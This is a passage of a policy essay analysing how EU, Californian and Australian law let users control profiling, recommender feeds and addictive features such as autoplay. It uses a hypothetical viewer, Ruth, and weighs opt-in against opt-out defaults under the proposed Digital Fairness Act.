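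In a 2023 case about Meta, the Court of Justice doubted that personalized content was necessary for providing a social network, so companies will find the last argument harder to use. The third row is more of a problem. Someone trying to stop gambling has an obvious reason connected with his situation. Ruth has only a preference about her evenings, and the company might reply that everybody would sometimes like to watch less television. The law lets her stop profiling for direct marketing unconditionally, but requires her to give reasons when the same profile orders her feed, although the feed may influence her tastes more than any advertisement does.

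These rights may also become narrower. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR that would let companies refuse or charge for access requests from people who abuse the right for purposes other than protecting their data. Researchers, journalists and people preparing lawsuits use access requests to find out how companies profile users, and companies could call these requests abusive. The proposal would also make the definition of personal data depend more on whether the organisation holding the information can identify the person.

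California's rights have a different gap. People can correct inaccurate information, but the right to delete covers information a business collected "from" them. On a literal reading, Ruth's Californian counterpart could delete her watch history but not the conclusion the company drew from it. She can also tell a business to limit its use of sensitive information, such as data about her health, but that right does not apply if the business collects or uses the information without the purpose of inferring characteristics about her. Few other rules in privacy law depend on whether a company is trying to work out what someone is like.

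### Switching profiling off

Article 27 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms, apart from small ones, to explain in their terms the main parameters of their recommender systems and any options users have to change them. If a platform offers several options, users must be able to switch between them at any time, using a control they can easily reach from where the recommendations appear. Article 38 requires very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to also offer at least one version of each recommender system that does not use profiling.

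Article 27 therefore guarantees something like Bovens's type transparency, and Article 38 guarantees an option without profiling, but a platform doesn't have to offer anything between the two. If Ruth chooses the version without profiling, she may get the most popular videos in her country or posts from accounts she follows. She loses the cookery videos she likes and may still see no painting.

In October 2025, the Amsterdam District Court ordered Meta to preserve Dutch users' choice of a feed without profiling on Facebook and Instagram, and to make that option easier to find. Bits of Freedom, a digital rights group, had sued Meta because the apps returned these users to the profiled feed when they moved to another part of the app or reopened it. The court ruled that this was a prohibited dark pattern, meaning a design that steers people towards a choice they would not otherwise make. Meta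 had two weeks to comply, after which it would owe €100,000 a day, up to €5 million. The ruling came in preliminary proceedings, where a judge can order urgent measures before a full trial. Meta said it would appeal, and argued that the European Commission should handle such questions instead of national courts.

The court's reasoning supports one of Trattner's requirements, that a choice stay in force until the user deliberately changes it. Without this requirement, Ruth might have to switch profiling off every time she opens an app, and the company could profile her whenever she forgot.

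The Commission went further for children in its July 2025 guidelines on protecting minors under the DSA. It recommends that platforms let minors reset their recommendations completely and permanently, and that they give more weight to what minors say they want to see than to engagement signals. After a permanent reset, a platform could not use the old data again, though a teenager could still rebuild the same profile through new viewing. The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission uses them when it judges whether a platform protects minors as the DSA requires.

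Australia is considering a law that would make it easier for social media users to find the option to turn off algorithmic recommendations. *Australia unveils landmark Bill to let social media users opt out* (Pearlman, 2026) describes a draft Digital Duty of Care Bill, published on 8 September 2026, that would require platforms such as Facebook, Instagram and TikTok to show users a pop-up message letting them opt out. Those who did would see content from friends and people they follow. Platforms that failed to comply could be fined up to A$109 million. The offer would go to existing users as well as new ones, according to the Associated Press' *Australian social media users to be offered choice to opt out* (2026). In practice, it would apply to people aged 16 and over, because Australia has banned under-16s from holding social media accounts since December 2025. The government plans to consult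 the public on the draft.

Analysts told Pearlman that platforms had evaded the EU's version partly by making the option hard to find. A pop-up prevents that, but people see it only once, perhaps when they have opened the app to reply to a friend, and it gives them the same all-or-nothing choice that Ruth already has in Europe.

### Addictive features

People can also object to the features around a feed. Ruth may be happy with her recommendations but not want the next video to start by itself. No GDPR right deals with this directly, but Spain's data protection authority (AEPD) argues in *Addictive Design and Digital Platforms* that using personal data to make a service addictive can breach the GDPR's general principles, including fairness and data minimisation. Ruth could complain to a regulator on that basis, but she would have to persuade it that autoplay depends on misusing her data.

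The DSA does not mention addictive design in its main provisions. Article 34 requires very large platforms to assess the risks their services create, including those to people's wellbeing. DSA Observatory's *How Have Platforms Addressed Addictive Design Under DSA* points to Recital 83, an explanatory passage which says that such risks may come from interfaces that stimulate "behavioural addictions". The Commission has begun to enforce this reading. In February 2026, it preliminarily found that TikTok's design breached the DSA, partly because endless scrolling could put people into "autopilot mode". *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that TikTok called the findings "categorically false" and promised to challenge them. *EU: Meta's autoplay and infinite scroll breach the DSA* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in July the Commission made similar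 preliminary findings against Facebook and Instagram over autoplay and infinite scroll, which could lead to a fine of up to $12 billion.

If the Commission wins these cases, it could make companies redesign their apps for everybody. That would help people who can't or don't use settings, but it would not give Ruth a right of her own. She would have to wait for the Commission to act, and someone who likes endless scrolling would have no say.

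The Digital Fairness Act, which the Commission proposed on 11 November 2026, would give individuals a control over such features. It would replace the EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026), in *From Buzzword to Legal Category*, note that this proposal and the Commission's slightly earlier KIDS Act proposal are the first EU legislative texts to use "addictive design" in their operative provisions. Neither is law, and as of 12 November the European Parliament and the Council of the EU had not taken positions on the Digital Fairness Act (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, *The Digital Fairness Act*, 2026). The rules would apply 12 months after the act entered into force, which is a short time for so much redesign, according to the blog.

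Article 17 would require services to let people switch off features that encourage compulsive use. *Digital Fairness Act: EU moves to outlaw dark patterns* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that it would cover both features that a company designed for this purpose and features whose effect it could reasonably have foreseen. Including foreseeable effects matters because a recommender can encourage compulsive use without anybody at the company intending it. A company with good records of how long people watch would struggle to claim that it couldn't have known. Article 17 names autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, streaks (which reward people for returning every day) and some interactions with AI, according to *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026). A company might therefore have to let people stop its AI companion from pleading with them not to leave.

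The proposal would also treat continuing to use a service as a "transactional decision", as Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*. Regulators had already interpreted the 2005 directive this way, but the new wording would leave less room for argument. Consumer law mainly protects people from tricks that make them buy things, and Ruth pays nothing for her feed. Under the proposal, a company that manipulated her into watching for another hour could not defend itself by saying that she hadn't bought anything.

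Article 12 would restrict advertising based on profiling. Traders could not target it at anyone they know "with reasonable certainty" to be a minor, or base it on special categories of data, which include health, religion, political opinions and sexual orientation. The DSA already has similar rules for online platforms, so the main effect would be on other businesses, such as online shops. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog notes that the Commission had preferred a broader ban in its impact assessment, covering personalized advertising that exploits people's vulnerabilities, but Article 12 leaves it out.

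This omission could matter to Ruth, because loneliness is not a special category of data unless a court treats it as information about her health. An art shop might therefore comply with Article 12 even if it worked out when she felt lonely and advertised easels to her at those moments. She could still complain that the practice was unfair in general. Under the proposal, personal circumstances can make a consumer vulnerable, but only if they are "of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". Feeling lonely on an ordinary evening may not meet that standard, and Ruth might not want to prove that it did.

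### On or off by default?

The sharpest dispute about the Digital Fairness Act concerns people who never change their settings. The Commission considered requiring companies to turn attention-maximizing features off by default. According to Domínguez de Olazábal, it rejected this option in its impact assessment, partly out of concern that it would disrupt business models and the consumer experience. The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* (2026) reports that Michael McGrath, the commissioner responsible, described the proposal's aim as "more choice and control for consumers".

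Domínguez de Olazábal advises European Digital Rights (EDRi), an association of digital rights groups whose *Breaking the extractive digital business model* (2026) had called for "fairness by design and by default". She replies that an off switch leaves people to protect themselves against features that companies deliberately design and test. She compares it to cookie banners, which companies made so tedious that people blamed the law. She also says that enjoying a service shows very little about whether someone wants a company to keep testing ways to hold them there longer than they intended. This is close to the distinction between first-order and second-order preferences. Other consumer advocates are more positive. *EU's plan to tackle manipulative digital practices will benefit consumers* (2026), from the European Consumer Organisation (BEUC), supports the proposal.

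To support her case, Domínguez de Olazábal cites the Commission's public consultation, in which 58% of respondents who wanted EU action on addictive design favoured letting consumers opt in. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, partly because the figure excludes everyone who opposed EU action. If 70% of all respondents had supported action and nobody else wanted opt-in, for example, the share favouring it would be about 41%. The consultation did favour regulation overall, with 72% of respondents wanting new binding rules, according to Agence Europe's *European citizens want Commission to take stronger action to regulate addictive designs*. But neither figure is an estimate of what Europeans in general want, because people who answer a consultation on consumer law tend to have strong opinions about it.

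Suppose that 40 out of 100 users want autoplay, 40 don't want it and 20 don't care, and that only 30% of people with the wrong setting ever change it. If autoplay is on by default, 12 of the 40 who don't want it turn it off and the other 28 keep it. If it is off by default, 12 of the 40 who want it turn it on and the other 28 go without. Both defaults leave 28 people with the wrong setting, so the number of errors is no reason to choose one over the other.

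One error is easier to notice than the other, however. Someone who misses autoplay sees the video stop and has to press a button, which may remind her that she could change the setting. Someone who keeps watching until one in the morning because of autoplay may blame herself and never look for a switch. The default also affects companies' motives. With autoplay on by default, a company that earns money from viewing time benefits if the switch is hard to find. If it cut the share of people who turn off unwanted autoplay from 30% to 5%, 38 people would be stuck with it instead of 28. With autoplay off by default, the same company would want everybody to know about the switch. It might pester people to turn autoplay on, but the proposed act would ban repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision.

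These are good reasons to prefer opt-in for features that work by keeping people from stopping. They apply less to a recommender that guesses which videos someone will enjoy, because without it many people would have a duller feed and might never learn why. "Disruption to business models" could also hurt users if advertising revenue pays for a free service they value. But this objection is still about what companies earn, and it isn't evidence of what any user wants.

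Most of the experts who discussed Australia's bill with Pearlman also preferred opt-in, but thought it would be more divisive and provoke a fierce reaction from technology companies. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese defended the opt-out as a matter of choice: "If people want to doomscroll… that's up to them." That is a good reason not to ban algorithmic feeds, but it doesn't favor either default, since people who want to doomscroll could also opt in.

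The existing rules and proposals differ in what happens to people who do nothing.

| Measure | Status | Result for someone who does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| DSA, Article 38 | In force | The platform can keep profiling her for her feed |
| Commission guidelines on minors | Non-binding | Features such as autoplay and streaks should be off |
| Australian draft bill | Draft, with consultation to follow | She gets a pop-up, but the algorithmic feed remains |
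| Digital Fairness Act, Article 17 | Proposed | Addictive features can stay on |

Another possibility is to have no default and make everyone answer before using the feature. Australia's pop-up comes close, but people can dismiss it without choosing. An answer would be better evidence of permission than an untouched setting. Legislators could avoid wearing people out by requiring the question only for the few features most likely to keep people watching against their own wishes.

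It is also unclear whether a company could defend a manipulative feature in court by letting users turn it off. Domínguez de Olazábal points out that some features covered by Article 17 might already be unlawful under the proposal's general bans on manipulative interfaces and unfair practices. If a court accepted an off switch as a defence, the company could keep such a feature. She wants legislators to rule out that defence.

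### Which second-order preferences the law recognizes

The law most strongly supports preferences about who uses an inference and for what. Ruth can veto direct marketing without giving a reason, and the rules on special categories of data prohibit some uses whether or not she objects. She has less say over whether a company makes an inference about her. She can usually ask to see the inference, and can sometimes stop the profiling that produced it, but she has no simple right to tell a company never to draw a particular conclusion.

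Some laws also regulate the means of influence, which preference-change preferences are about. Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause or are likely to cause significant harm. The bans on dark patterns and the proposed off switch go further, because they don't require harm on that scale. Except for the off switch, these rules apply the legislator's view of which methods are wrong. Ruth can't have flattery or repetition banned because she objects to them, or waive a ban because she would welcome being tricked into going to a class.

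Meta-preferences and conative preferences get almost no recognition. The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) opens with a purpose based mainly on welfare, which is to reduce consumer detriment, including harm to mental and physical wellbeing. The Commission estimates that its measures would prevent €13.7 billion of this detriment a year, including the value of lost time. But whether an evening of dating shows is lost time depends on whether the viewer wanted to spend it that way. The off switch would let each viewer decide that for herself, feature by feature, but not say what she would rather do instead.

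Ruth could therefore use her rights to obtain her watch history, stop targeted advertising, turn off autoplay and switch to a feed without profiling. None of these rights would require the company to help her become someone who paints. Article 27 comes closest, because it requires platforms to let people choose among whatever options the platform already offers, but a company can comply without offering one that accepts written requests. Legislators could require large platforms to accept such requests and to show that their feeds follow them. The Commission has taken a step in that direction, though only for people under 18, by advising that their stated wishes should count for more than their behaviour.
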